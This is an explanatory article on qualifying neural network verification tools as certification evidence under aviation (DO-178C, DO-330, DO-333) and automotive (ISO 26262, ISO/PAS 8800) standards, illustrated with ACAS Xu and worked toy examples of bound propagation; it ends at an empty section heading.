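# Qualifying neural network verification tools for use as certification evidence

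## What a neural network verifier does

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region. Testing checks the network's output only on chosen inputs. A verifier analyzes the whole region, which usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a proof also covers inputs that testers would not have thought to try.

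The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. A set of 45 small neural networks can replace the table in under 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks to test an early verifier, and they explained why simulation, the usual evidence, is not enough. Earlier certification work had put the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters rules out a wrong answer somewhere between the simulated ones.

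A verifier can rule out violations of a specified property if it works correctly, but it is software and can have bugs. Before a regulator or assessor accepts its proof as evidence that an aircraft or car is safe, someone has to show why the verifier should be trusted. Engineers call this work tool qualification.

### Properties

A property has two parts, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

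for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where f is the network, P picks out the region and Q is the condition. A counterexample is an input inside the region whose output breaks the condition.

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers: the distance from the drone to another aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right) and selects the one with the lowest score. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is dead ahead and closing. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, on a nearly opposite heading, and flying at 960 feet per second or more, while the drone is flying at 980 or more. For every input in that region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

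Local robustness is the other common kind of property. It requires the network to give the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ by at most a small distance ε from those of a chosen input x₀, such as a photograph. Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check this at five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, Reluplex found an input within 0.05 that changed the advisory and proved that none exists within 0.025. Robustness guarantees only that the label does not change within the given distance, so the label may still be wrong.

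In practice the user supplies the network as an ONNX file and the property as a VNN-LIB file. The VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, the opposite of what the user hopes to prove, so many tools print "unsat" (no input satisfies the description) when the property holds.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without these nonlinear functions, the network would reduce to one linear formula and be easy to verify.

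Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

The input region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the property is y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that the property is true. At most one of the neurons is above zero at a time, so y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. A verifier has to reach this answer by a procedure that also works on networks too large for a person to check by hand.

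The procedure that needs the least computation passes intervals forward through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct, but it is above 1.5, so the verdict is "unknown". The bound is loose because the procedure handles the two neurons separately. h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = −1, so the sum combines two maxima that never occur at the same input.

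Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formula. Between −1 and 1 the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Hence h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, and by the same argument h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, 1 is below 1.5, and the verdict is "holds".

The verifier can also prove the property by splitting the region at x = 0. On the right half, h₂ is zero and h₁ equals x, so even the crude intervals give y ≤ 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the left half. The two halves cover the whole region, so the property holds.

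If the property is instead y ≤ 0.8, it is false. A search soon reaches x = 1, where y = 1, so the verifier returns "violated" with x = 1 as the counterexample.

### From two neurons to thousands

The interval and linear calculations are both forms of bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron, layer by layer. In the linear form, the verifier encloses a ReLU between two straight lines if its input z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which becomes (z + 1)/2 when l = −1 and u = 1. The lower line is αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign over the region needs no approximation, because there it either copies its input or outputs zero.

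The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards, one layer at a time, until a single linear function of the inputs bounds the output over the whole region. Finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function over a box takes almost no computation, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range is worse. The entire pass takes about as much computation as the backward pass used in training, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by developers of the α,β-CROWN verifier.

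On deep networks the slack accumulates, and one pass often proves nothing. Verifiers then use branch and bound. They keep a list of unsettled regions, compute bounds on each, remove those where the bounds prove the property and split the rest. The verifier returns "holds" if the list becomes empty, "violated" if it finds a counterexample and "unknown" if it runs out of time. Li and colleagues split the input ranges, which suits control problems with only a few inputs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) verified image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs, by splitting individual ReLUs into an active case (z ≥ 0) and an inactive one (z < 0). In the toy network the two kinds of split are equivalent.

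Once the verifier has split every ReLU that can change sign, the network is linear on each piece and needs no approximation. Splitting n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Real instances tend to be easier than the worst case. Reluplex proved the first ACAS Xu property on 41 of the 45 networks, using about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing in total, and timed out on the other four.

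A third route hands the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Each ReLU gets an extra variable b that must be 0 or 1. For h₁ in the toy network the constraints are

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ b, h₁ ≤ x + 1 − b

The constraints force h₁ = x when b = 1 and h₁ = 0 when b = 0. This is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has linear constraints and some whole-number variables. A MILP solver such as the commercial product Gurobi can maximise y under these constraints and will return exactly 1. If the solver lets b take fractional values, the best limit it can derive is h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, the same line as before, so the methods are more similar than they look. The exact version scales badly. In 2017 Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight simple ACAS Xu queries with four hours for each, and it solved three. α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

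Bound propagation is faster than linear programming because it consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very well. The regions in branch and bound are also independent of each other, so one GPU can bound tens of thousands of them at once. The linear-programming solvers in older branch-and-bound tools are hard to run in parallel this way, but unlike early bound propagation, they can account for the constraint that each ReLU split adds. Wang and colleagues added that constraint to bound propagation through an extra multiplier, β. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, as does any α between 0 and 1, so the program can tune both for a few steps and stop at any time with a valid bound. The resulting method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

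*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the best tools in the latest edition of this yearly competition again combined GPU bound propagation with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 as "holds" and 1,182 as "violated".

### Why "holds" is the hard verdict

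A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete. It proved nothing false about the toy network, but it could not prove y ≤ 1.5. Branch and bound that handles every ReLU case exactly is both sound and complete in theory. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier still returns "unknown" when it reaches its time limit, which is inconvenient for the user but not dangerous.

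The dangerous error is a false "holds", and a small programming mistake can cause one. Suppose a programmer drops the constant from the upper line, so that the program uses h₁ ≤ x/2 and h₂ ≤ −x/2. It now derives y ≤ 0 and returns "holds" for the false property y ≤ 0.8, with nothing odd in the output. The method is still sound, but the program is not. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that implementations of sound verification algorithms sometimes contain such bugs. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also break soundness, even when the code does what its author intended.

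A wrong "violated" verdict is easy to catch because the verifier also returns an input, and anyone can run the network on it and check the result without knowing how the verifier found it. A "holds" verdict is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs, so no single test can confirm it. The user must either trust the verifier or recheck its reasoning, and a written-out proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

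VNN-COMP's organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" has to produce a counterexample, which the organisers replay on the network with a standard program, ONNX Runtime. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but a mistaken "holds" is not penalised if no other tool finds the counterexample. So α,β-CROWN's 1,182 "violated" verdicts have been checked directly, while its 1,982 "holds" verdicts rest mostly on confidence in the program and on the failure of a dozen other tools to refute them. That is reasonable for a competition, but an aviation authority would want more evidence.

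### Certification credit and tool qualification

Certification is an authority's legal recognition that a product complies with its requirements. Cofer (2015) set out the vocabulary in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, a talk by the avionics company Rockwell Collins for researchers who build verification tools. Airborne software normally follows the DO-178C standard, which sets 71 objectives for software whose failure would be catastrophic. Certification evidence is whatever the applicant shows the authority to convince it that every required step was done. In Cofer's example, the evidence covers which tool the applicant used, why the tool is acceptable, why a thousand tests are enough and finally, "almost incidentally", the test results.

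An applicant earns certification credit for an activity when the authority accepts that it satisfies an objective. To earn credit for using a tool, the applicant must qualify the tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that certification requires and nobody verifies its output. Tool qualification is meant to give at least as much confidence as the process that the tool replaced. The authority grants credit within a particular project, so the credit does not transfer from one aircraft to the next.

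DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on mathematical proof methods, requires the verification method to be sound, and peer-reviewed papers are the typical evidence of soundness. Tool qualification covers whether the program implements the method correctly.

Suppose a company wants to use a verifier's "holds" result on ACAS Xu Property 3 in place of a batch of simulated encounters. The company needs to qualify the verifier because the tool eliminates a required process and nobody checks its output. Qualification isn't needed if the verifier returns "violated" and an engineer checks the result by replaying the counterexample, or if the engineers still do all the required tests. The amount of work qualification takes depends on the tool's assigned level, which aviation's DO-330 and the car industry's ISO 26262 determine differently.

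The company has five ways to proceed. It can qualify the verifier itself, with evidence that the program does what its users rely on it to do. It can have the verifier produce a proof certificate with every "holds" result, and qualify only the much smaller program that checks the certificates. It can use a verifier designed for certification from the start. It can run two dissimilar verifiers and accept "holds" only when both return it. Or it can claim no certification credit for the verifier, use it to find faults during development, and meet every objective by other means.

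## How DO-330 and ISO 26262 classify a verifier

The aviation standard DO-330 and the automotive standard ISO 26262 both require more evidence for a tool whose errors could do more harm. They assess that harm differently, so the same verifier can be classified at the lowest level under DO-330 and the highest under ISO 26262.

### The three criteria in aviation

DO-178C assigns airborne software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. A failure can be catastrophic at level A and can cause serious injuries at level B. At level C it significantly reduces safety margins, at level D it inconveniences the crew, and at level E it has no effect on safety.

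Section 12.2 of DO-178C then sorts tools by what an error in the tool could do to that software. Pothon (2015), a certification consultant, lists the criteria in *Dissimilar tools*:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification process and could fail to detect an error. In addition, the applicant uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
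- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, and criterion 2 does not apply.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), where TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 (could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 (could miss an error, and replaces other checks) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
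| Criterion 3 (could miss an error) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-178C assigns these levels, and DO-330 sets the objectives for each. The committee separated the documents so that other industries could use DO-330 with their own criteria.

The usual example of a criterion 1 tool is a code generator, because the source code it writes ends up on the aircraft. A neural network verifier produces a verdict and sometimes a counterexample, neither of which goes on the aircraft. A wrong verdict can leave an existing fault in the network, but it doesn't add one. Even if engineers retrain the network on the verifier's counterexamples, the training program produces the new weights, and the engineers have to verify the new network from the beginning. So a verifier falls under criterion 2 or criterion 3.

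The choice between criteria 2 and 3 depends on the credit that the applicant claims, so the same program with the same output can fall under either. Pothon (2013) explains the reasoning in *DO-330/ED-215*. DO-178C requires applicants to check software in several ways, so that one check can catch what another misses. A program that checks source code against a coding standard earns credit for that one objective, and all the other checks stay in place. If the applicant argues that a tool is thorough enough to make another check unnecessary, an error in the tool is more likely to reach the aircraft. The standard therefore raises the tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4 at levels A and B, but not at levels C and D.

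### One verdict, two claims

Suppose the ACAS Xu networks were level A software and a verifier returned "holds" for Property 3, the rule about an intruder dead ahead and closing. The company would have to choose which objective this verdict satisfies. In a comparable example from Cofer, engineers used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, to show that the detailed design of a flight guidance system complied with its high-level requirements. By analogy, Property 3 is the high-level requirement and the trained network is the design.

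If the company claims credit only for that objective and still runs every test it would have run without the verifier, criterion 3 applies and the verifier needs TQL-5.

The company might also use the verdict to drop tests of the executable code in the region that Property 3 covers. Testing is a different verification process from the verifier's analysis, so criterion 2 applies and the verifier needs TQL-4. Pothon gives nearly the same example, a proof tool whose results justify eliminating certain tests.

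The border between criteria 2 and 3 can be disputed. The company in the previous section wanted to use the verdict in place of a batch of simulated encounters. It could argue that the encounters and the proof serve the same objective, so the verifier only automates the process it replaces and falls under criterion 3. The authority could reply that a simulated encounter tests more than Property 3, because it follows the network through a whole sequence of advisories, and that dropping it removes a separate check. It would be safer for the company to plan for the authority's reading. The company has to state the credit and the proposed TQL in its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which the authority sees early in the project, so it will learn the answer before it has done most of the work.

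The reasoning behind TQL-5 is weaker for neural networks than for ordinary code. It depends on the remaining checks having a fair chance of catching what the tool missed, but the company wanted a verifier because tests can miss a violation that lies between the tested points. The remaining tests would catch a gross mistake, such as the verifier loading the wrong network, but probably not a false "holds" when the violation occupies a tiny part of the region.

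### What TQL-5 requires

At TQL-5 the tool's user does all the qualification work and needs no data from the developer. Pothon goes through the DO-330 table that lists the main objectives. The user establishes that the tool needs qualification, writes the tool operational requirements, and installs the tool in the environment where engineers will use it. For verification, the user checks the requirements and then checks that the tool complies with them. For validation, the user reviews whether the requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and runs the tool to see whether it meets the project's needs.

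The operational requirements describe what the tool does for its user, and they can leave out functions that the user does not need. For a verifier, they might specify:

- the kinds of layers and the largest network that the program accepts;
- the part of the VNN-LIB format that it can read;
- the graphics processor and the library versions that it runs on;
- that it returns "holds" only if no input in the region violates the property.

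According to Cofer, the expected evidence is a set of test cases that demonstrate compliance with these requirements. The network y = |x| from the previous section could supply two of them. When x is between −1 and 1, the program should return "holds" for y ≤ 1.5 and "violated" for y ≤ 0.8. The faulty program that dropped the constant from its upper line derives y ≤ 0, so it would pass the first test and fail the second. A suite containing only true properties would not expose a program that returns "holds" too easily.

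Tests cannot establish the last requirement in the list, since it covers every network and every property that the program accepts. But TQL-5 requires nothing stronger than tests. Cofer told an audience of researchers that qualification sets a lower bar for verification tools than they imagine.

Some smaller objectives also require the user to identify and archive the exact version of the tool, confirm that the work followed the approved plans, and analyze the tool's known problems to decide whether any affect the operational requirements. DO-330 introduced this analysis of known problems at every level, and Pothon concedes that it can be hard without information from the vendor. It should be easier for an open-source verifier whose developers record bugs in public. A company could therefore qualify a university's verifier at TQL-5 without the university's help.

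### What TQL-4 adds

TQL-4 also requires data from the tool's developer. Pothon describes an additional document, the tool requirements, which must cover every function in the tool, including those the user does not need. The developer must also describe the tool's architecture in more detail, and someone must verify that the tool complies with the tool requirements.

The difference between TQL-5 and TQL-4 is large for a program with many options. A user of α,β-CROWN who needs only branch and bound could leave its MILP part out of the operational requirements at TQL-5, but at TQL-4 someone has to write requirements for that part too. Alternatively, DO-330 allows qualifying only some of the functions if a protection mechanism keeps the others from affecting their results.

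The tool requirements should also identify how the tool can fail and define its response to each failure, so that a failure does not lead to a wrong output. For example, a verifier might be required to return "unknown", never "holds", when it runs out of memory.

According to Cofer, a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must satisfy essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself, and in 2015 he considered qualifying development tools at these levels still difficult. DO-330 does relax some checks at the less strict levels. At TQL-1 and TQL-2 only, reviewers must confirm that the developer has correctly identified the tool's external components, such as the memory-allocation and file-handling routines it calls. This matters for verifiers because they leave most of their arithmetic to external libraries, and at TQL-4 no objective specifically requires a reviewer to check the list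 of them.

Research code rarely comes with this kind of documentation. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research verifier for ordinary software, lists what the developers would need to qualify the tool: a document of operational requirements, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and a configuration management system that ensures engineers use the qualified version. The survey calls the conflict with rapid development acute, because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need qualification again.

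The simplest option for an applicant who lacks the developer's data is to keep the other tests, claim credit only for the objective that the verifier analyzes, and qualify the verifier at TQL-5. DO-330 also lets an applicant supply missing data for a commercial off-the-shelf tool. With an open-source verifier, a company could try to do the same by working out the requirements and architecture from the code, which would be slow but would not depend on the researchers. Using two dissimilar verifiers might also lower the required TQL, under conditions discussed in a later section.

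Pothon describes a slower route that uses service history. The company first qualifies the tool at TQL-5, keeps all its other checks, and records over time whether they ever find an error the tool missed. If they never do, the company can propose dropping them and support TQL-4 with the earlier qualification and the recorded history. This makes sense for a tool that checks ordinary code, where tests often find errors. Years of clean tests would be weaker evidence for a neural network verifier, because the tests would probably have missed a rare violation anyway.

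The authority may also agree to a lower TQL than the table gives, based on how significant the claimed credit is and how likely other activities are to detect the same errors. Pothon doubted that applicants would find this provision any easier to use than the note it replaced.

### Soundness of the method and of the code

Besides qualifying the program, the company must show that the method behind it is sound, as DO-333 requires. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide by AdaCore, which sells compilers and proof tools, defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. The model must be precise and unambiguous, with a mathematically defined syntax and meaning, and the analysis must be sound.

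For a verifier, the formal model is the network written as a mathematical function, and the formal analysis is bound propagation combined with branch and bound. The applicant has to justify the method to the authority early, typically in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, and needs details of the underlying theory from the tool's provider.

A verifier can use a sound method and still have faulty code. For example, it may bound a ReLU from above with the line u(z − l)/(u − l). One proof on paper establishes, for every network, that this line never falls below the ReLU between l and u. The proof does not establish that the program computes the line for each neuron with the right l and u. Cofer explains that DO-333 leaves the correctness of the code to tool qualification to avoid making the requirements stricter. At TQL-5, the applicant therefore has a general proof for the mathematics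 and a limited number of tests for the code.

Rounding could be classed as part of the method or part of the code. Published soundness proofs usually assume exact real numbers, while the program calculates with limited precision. If the authority treats rounding as part of the method, the published proof may not cover the program's calculation. If it treats rounding as part of the code, the company has to find any resulting errors through testing.

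Under DO-333, formal analysis with a sound method can satisfy nearly all verification objectives, according to AdaCore, including those normally met by testing the executable code against its requirements. It can't replace the tests that show the code is compatible with the computer on the aircraft. AdaCore also says that replacing tests with proofs is new in avionics and that experience is limited. Someone also has to show that the compiler preserves the properties proved about the source code. One way is to compile the program with and without the run-time checks that correspond to the proofs, run the integration tests on both versions, and confirm that the results are the same.

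A verifier analyzes the network as an ONNX file, which is usually further from the executable code than source code is. Before the company can use the verdict to justify dropping tests of the executable, it has to show that the executable computes the same function as the file, or one close enough that the property still holds.

### The automotive classification

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools in clause 11 of part 8. *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a paper by the software testing tool vendor LDRA, reproduces the 2018 edition's classification, which has two inputs.

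Tool impact (TI) is TI2 if a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle or fail to detect one, and TI1 otherwise.

Tool error detection (TD) is how confident the organization can be that it would prevent or detect the tool's wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 anything lower. The organization estimates this itself and has to document its reasons.

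Together the two inputs give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, and TCL3 is the most demanding level.

A verifier that a company uses as evidence is TI2, because a false "holds" verdict means that it has failed to detect an error. Its TD depends on how likely later steps are to catch the mistake. Building the network into the vehicle's software will not reveal it, because the compiler does not use the verdict. Integration and road tests try a limited number of inputs and may miss the ones that violate the property, especially if the company has dropped some tests because of the verdict. With no later step likely to catch the mistake, the company cannot claim even medium confidence, so the verifier is TD3 and therefore TCL3.

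The result depends on how the company uses the verifier. If the company uses it only to find counterexamples and replays each one on the network, it will catch any wrong "violated" verdict, which supports TD1 and TCL1. A trusted program that rechecks a proof certificate for every "holds" verdict could also support TD1 for the verifier, but the company would have to justify its trust in that program. A company that keeps its full set of tests might argue for TD2 and TCL2. That argument faces the same objection as TQL-5, because the tests would have to catch rare violations, which they are known to be bad at catching.

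LDRA places its own testing tools at TCL1 or TCL2 and considers only TCL2 realistic in general. These tools check programming rules and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. An engineer can compare their reports with the code line by line, but cannot check a verifier's "holds" verdict that way.

For tools above TCL1, the standard offers four qualification methods and rates them by ASIL, the car industry's risk grade, which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). LDRA reproduces the ratings for TCL2, where "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended:

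| Method, for tools at TCL2 | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | ++ | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the tool development process | ++ | ++ | ++ | + |
| Validation of the software tool | + | + | + | ++ |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | + | + | + | ++ |

The ISO 26262-8 ratings of qualification methods for TCL3 differ from those for TCL2 only at ASIL C. For a TCL3 tool at that level, the standard highly recommends validation of the tool and development in accordance with a safety standard, and recommends the other two methods.

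Increased confidence from use means people have already used the tool for the same purpose, with comparable use cases and in similar circumstances. A verifier's record in academic competitions would be hard to present as such evidence, because the networks and the purpose differ from those of a car project. Evaluation of the development process often takes the form of a certificate from one of the TÜV organizations, which are German inspection and certification bodies. An assessor would look for process records, which research code tends to lack. Validation means testing the tool's features systematically against its requirements, which is possible for any program the company can run. Development in accordance with a safety standard is hard to add to a finished program, so it mostly suits new verifiers.

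For a TCL2 tool at ASIL D, LDRA's table gives "++" to both validation and development in accordance with a safety standard, and lists the other two methods as recommended. LDRA's commentary, however, says there is no alternative to validation. LDRA sells packages that support validation, which is a reason to trust the table over the commentary. Still, validation looks like the most practical of the four methods for an existing verifier at ASIL D.

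### Why the two scales disagree

In aviation, if a company keeps all its tests and uses a verifier only for the objective the verifier analyzes, the verifier needs TQL-5, the least demanding level, even for level A software. In a car project, an assessor could well classify the same verifier as TCL3, the most demanding level.

Part of the explanation is that DO-178C reserves its top levels for tools that can insert errors, such as code generators. Under ISO 26262, tools that insert errors and tools that miss them are both TI2, and the TCL then depends only on whether the error would be detected. The standards also account for the severity of a failure at different stages. In aviation the software level helps determine the TQL, while in the car industry the ASIL affects only the choice of qualification method, not the TCL.

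Validation at ASIL D and qualification at TQL-5 differ less in practice than in name. Both require the user to write down what the tool should do and test it in the environment where engineers will use it. LDRA describes the principles of DO-330 and of ISO 26262 at ASIL D as very similar, and its support packages for both contain test code, expected results and documents.

Costs differ under the two standards because a TÜV certificate can support a tool's use by many car suppliers but is irrelevant to a DO-330 project. Under DO-330, the applicant has to show that the tool is suitable for the specific project. AdaCore therefore recommends calling a vendor's tool "qualifiable" and reserving "qualified" for a tool within a specific project.

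### Rules for machine learning

DO-330 dates from 2011, and its criteria were written for software that people design and tools translate or check, whereas a neural network is produced by training. In *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) reviewed the tool classification in DO-330 and DO-200B, the standard for aeronautical databases, against how engineers develop machine-learning systems. They proposed extending the qualification criteria to cover data-management and model-training tools, and using tool qualification to compensate for known gaps in verification. Two of the difficulties they name are tracing the parts of a trained network back to requirements and measuring whether the tests cover it adequately.

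The need for an extension is clearest for data management tools. A program that selects or labels training data adds nothing directly to the airborne software, so criterion 1 does not obviously apply to it, yet its errors can change the trained weights. A verifier does not need the extension, because it checks a finished network and its errors have the effect that criteria 2 and 3 describe.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, tailors or extends ISO 26262 for AI systems in vehicles. Its clause 15 concerns confidence in the tools used to develop AI models, with one part on AI development frameworks and another on tools that support the AI safety life cycle, the sequence of safety work from requirements to operation. *ISO/PAS 8800*, a page by the tool qualification company Validas, explains that the principles of ISO 26262-8 clause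 11 apply directly to these tools, including verification tools. On that account, a verifier would go through the same TI and TD classification as under ISO 26262.

The catalogue entry from ISO (2024) adds that the specification gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. This gap should not affect most neural network verifiers, which analyze a network by computing bounds and splitting cases and do not rely on a trained model for their verdicts. The entry lists the specification, published in December 2024, as due for revision. A separate international standard on functional safety and AI systems, ISO 22440, was still a draft in June 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, points to an appendix in ISO 22440 on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

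Aviation has no published counterpart yet. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing ED-324, also called ARP6983, on the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026.

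The 2025 presentation described no new criteria for tools, so DO-178C and DO-330 remain the reference for a verifier. In a paper for international discussion, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. If a safety-related activity relies on outputs without that verification, EASA would require qualification at a level that matches the risk. The proposal concerns AI-based tools, but the same principle already applies to a verifier.

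The draft's scope matters more for the choice between TQL-4 and TQL-5. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of ED-324 covers only networks that are trained on labeled examples and stop learning once in service. It also excludes any function whose failure would call for a level above C. At level C, the table in DO-178C gives TQL-5 under both criterion 2 and criterion 3. An applicant who follows the first issue could therefore use a "holds" verdict to justify dropping other tests and still need only TQL-5, if the authority accepts the claim. At levels A and B, where dropping tests would raise the verifier to TQL-4, the first issue offers no route to approval, so the applicant would have to agree on another with the authority.

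## The case for qualifying the verifier itself

The most direct way to earn certification credit for a "holds" verdict is to qualify the program that produced it. Supporters of this approach say that researchers overestimate the work involved, and they can point to other verification tools that have been qualified.

### Why the bar is lower than researchers expect

The lower bar Cofer described applies to evidence. At TQL-5 the authority expects test cases, whereas a researcher might aim to prove the whole program correct. Cofer advised developers who want certification credit for their tools to keep their assurance research separate from the documents required for qualification.

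The argument against stricter qualification requirements is that they would discourage companies from using the tools. *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* (2015), the summary of a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar that Cofer helped organize, warns that unnecessarily expensive qualification "could do more harm than good" for this reason. A talk inspired by the seminar, *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*, compared several standards and was meant to show academic developers that qualifying a formal tool might not be very hard.

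If the rules were so strict that the ACAS Xu company gave up on its verifier, it would submit the networks to the authority with only simulated encounters as evidence, and nobody would have checked the inputs between the simulated points. A verifier with an occasional bug would still have found some violations there, so an imperfect verifier is better than none as long as the company keeps its tests. The argument is weaker if the company uses the verifier's results to justify dropping tests, because a false "holds" could then remove a test that would have caught the fault.

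Cofer also suggested qualifying a verification tool to avoid qualifying a development tool. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1, but a company can leave the generator unqualified and check its output with a code verifier at TQL-5. Training a neural network is similar, since the training program produces the weights that go on the aircraft. But a neural network verifier checks only the properties that somebody wrote down, while a code verifier can compare the generated code with the whole model it came from.

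Cofer saw a clear mismatch between the evidence that qualification requires for a formal tool, such as test cases, and the "right way" to establish assurance. He raised the idea of tailoring DO-330 to formal methods.

### The tools Airbus qualified

Airbus began moving formal verification tools from research to its avionics teams in 2001. It used the first three, Caveat, aiT and Stackanalyzer, for certification credit, so it had to qualify them under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes what each tool does.

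Caveat proves that a C function meets the logical requirements engineers have written for it. Since 2002 Airbus has used these proofs in place of unit tests on some of its most safety-critical programs. aiT computes an upper limit on a task's running time, and Stackanalyzer computes one on its stack memory. Both work on the same principle as bound propagation. They approximate all possible executions at once, so the limit may be too high but should never be too low.

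Qualifying a tool under DO-178B meant showing that it met its operational requirements under normal operating conditions. According to Souyris and colleagues, in practice this means defining representative cases and checking that the tool gives the expected results. DO-178B had no special requirements for formal tools. According to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, aiT and Stackanalyzer now come with a safety manual on the qualification data that DO-330 requires.

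Of the three, Caveat is the closest to a verifier whose verdict replaces tests, but it is a weaker precedent than it looks because DO-178B put all verification tools in one class. Under DO-178C, an authority could argue that a proof about source code falls under criterion 2 if it replaces tests of the executable, which would mean TQL-4 at levels A and B.

Airbus also needed more than a qualified tool. It had to show that properties proved on the source code still held for the compiled code, and that the set of properties covered everything the function does. Airbus made the second argument with formal proof and reviews, but that argument would be much harder to make for a neural network. Property 3 covers one kind of encounter, and a set of properties that covered every encounter would amount to a full specification of the network.

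### Alt-Ergo on the A350

Alt-Ergo is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas involving arithmetic and other theories can be true. It is more similar to a neural network verifier than the Airbus tools are, and the verifier Reluplex is also an SMT solver. Tinelli's *Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools* (2015) describes how Alt-Ergo was qualified for Airbus, where it helped verify C code on the A350 airliner.

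The qualification covered only version 0.94 of Alt-Ergo. Inria, the French research institute for computer science, wrote 65 pages describing the qualified modules and their inference rules, the individual reasoning steps the solver may take. Each section gave precise requirements for the tool. The package included about 600 tests of correctness and coverage, and a version of Alt-Ergo that produced traces for those requirements. The team disabled every feature it had not qualified. The qualified modules include arithmetic, quantifiers and the propositional engine, but not arrays or bit vectors, which Alt-Ergo also supports.

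The work took two to three person-months. Part of the difficulty was finding a set of rules and requirements that covered the whole tool, and the team would have to repeat the process for any later version. But it also gave the developers a reason to review all of their code, and they improved some of it.

Alt-Ergo was unusually well suited to qualification. It had only about 10,000 lines of code, written in a style close to its formal description, and its developers had already proved the core correct in the proof assistant Coq. The qualification package also described the solver's internal reasoning, although TQL-5 requires only a description from the user's point of view.

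### Simulated qualifications and a recent compiler

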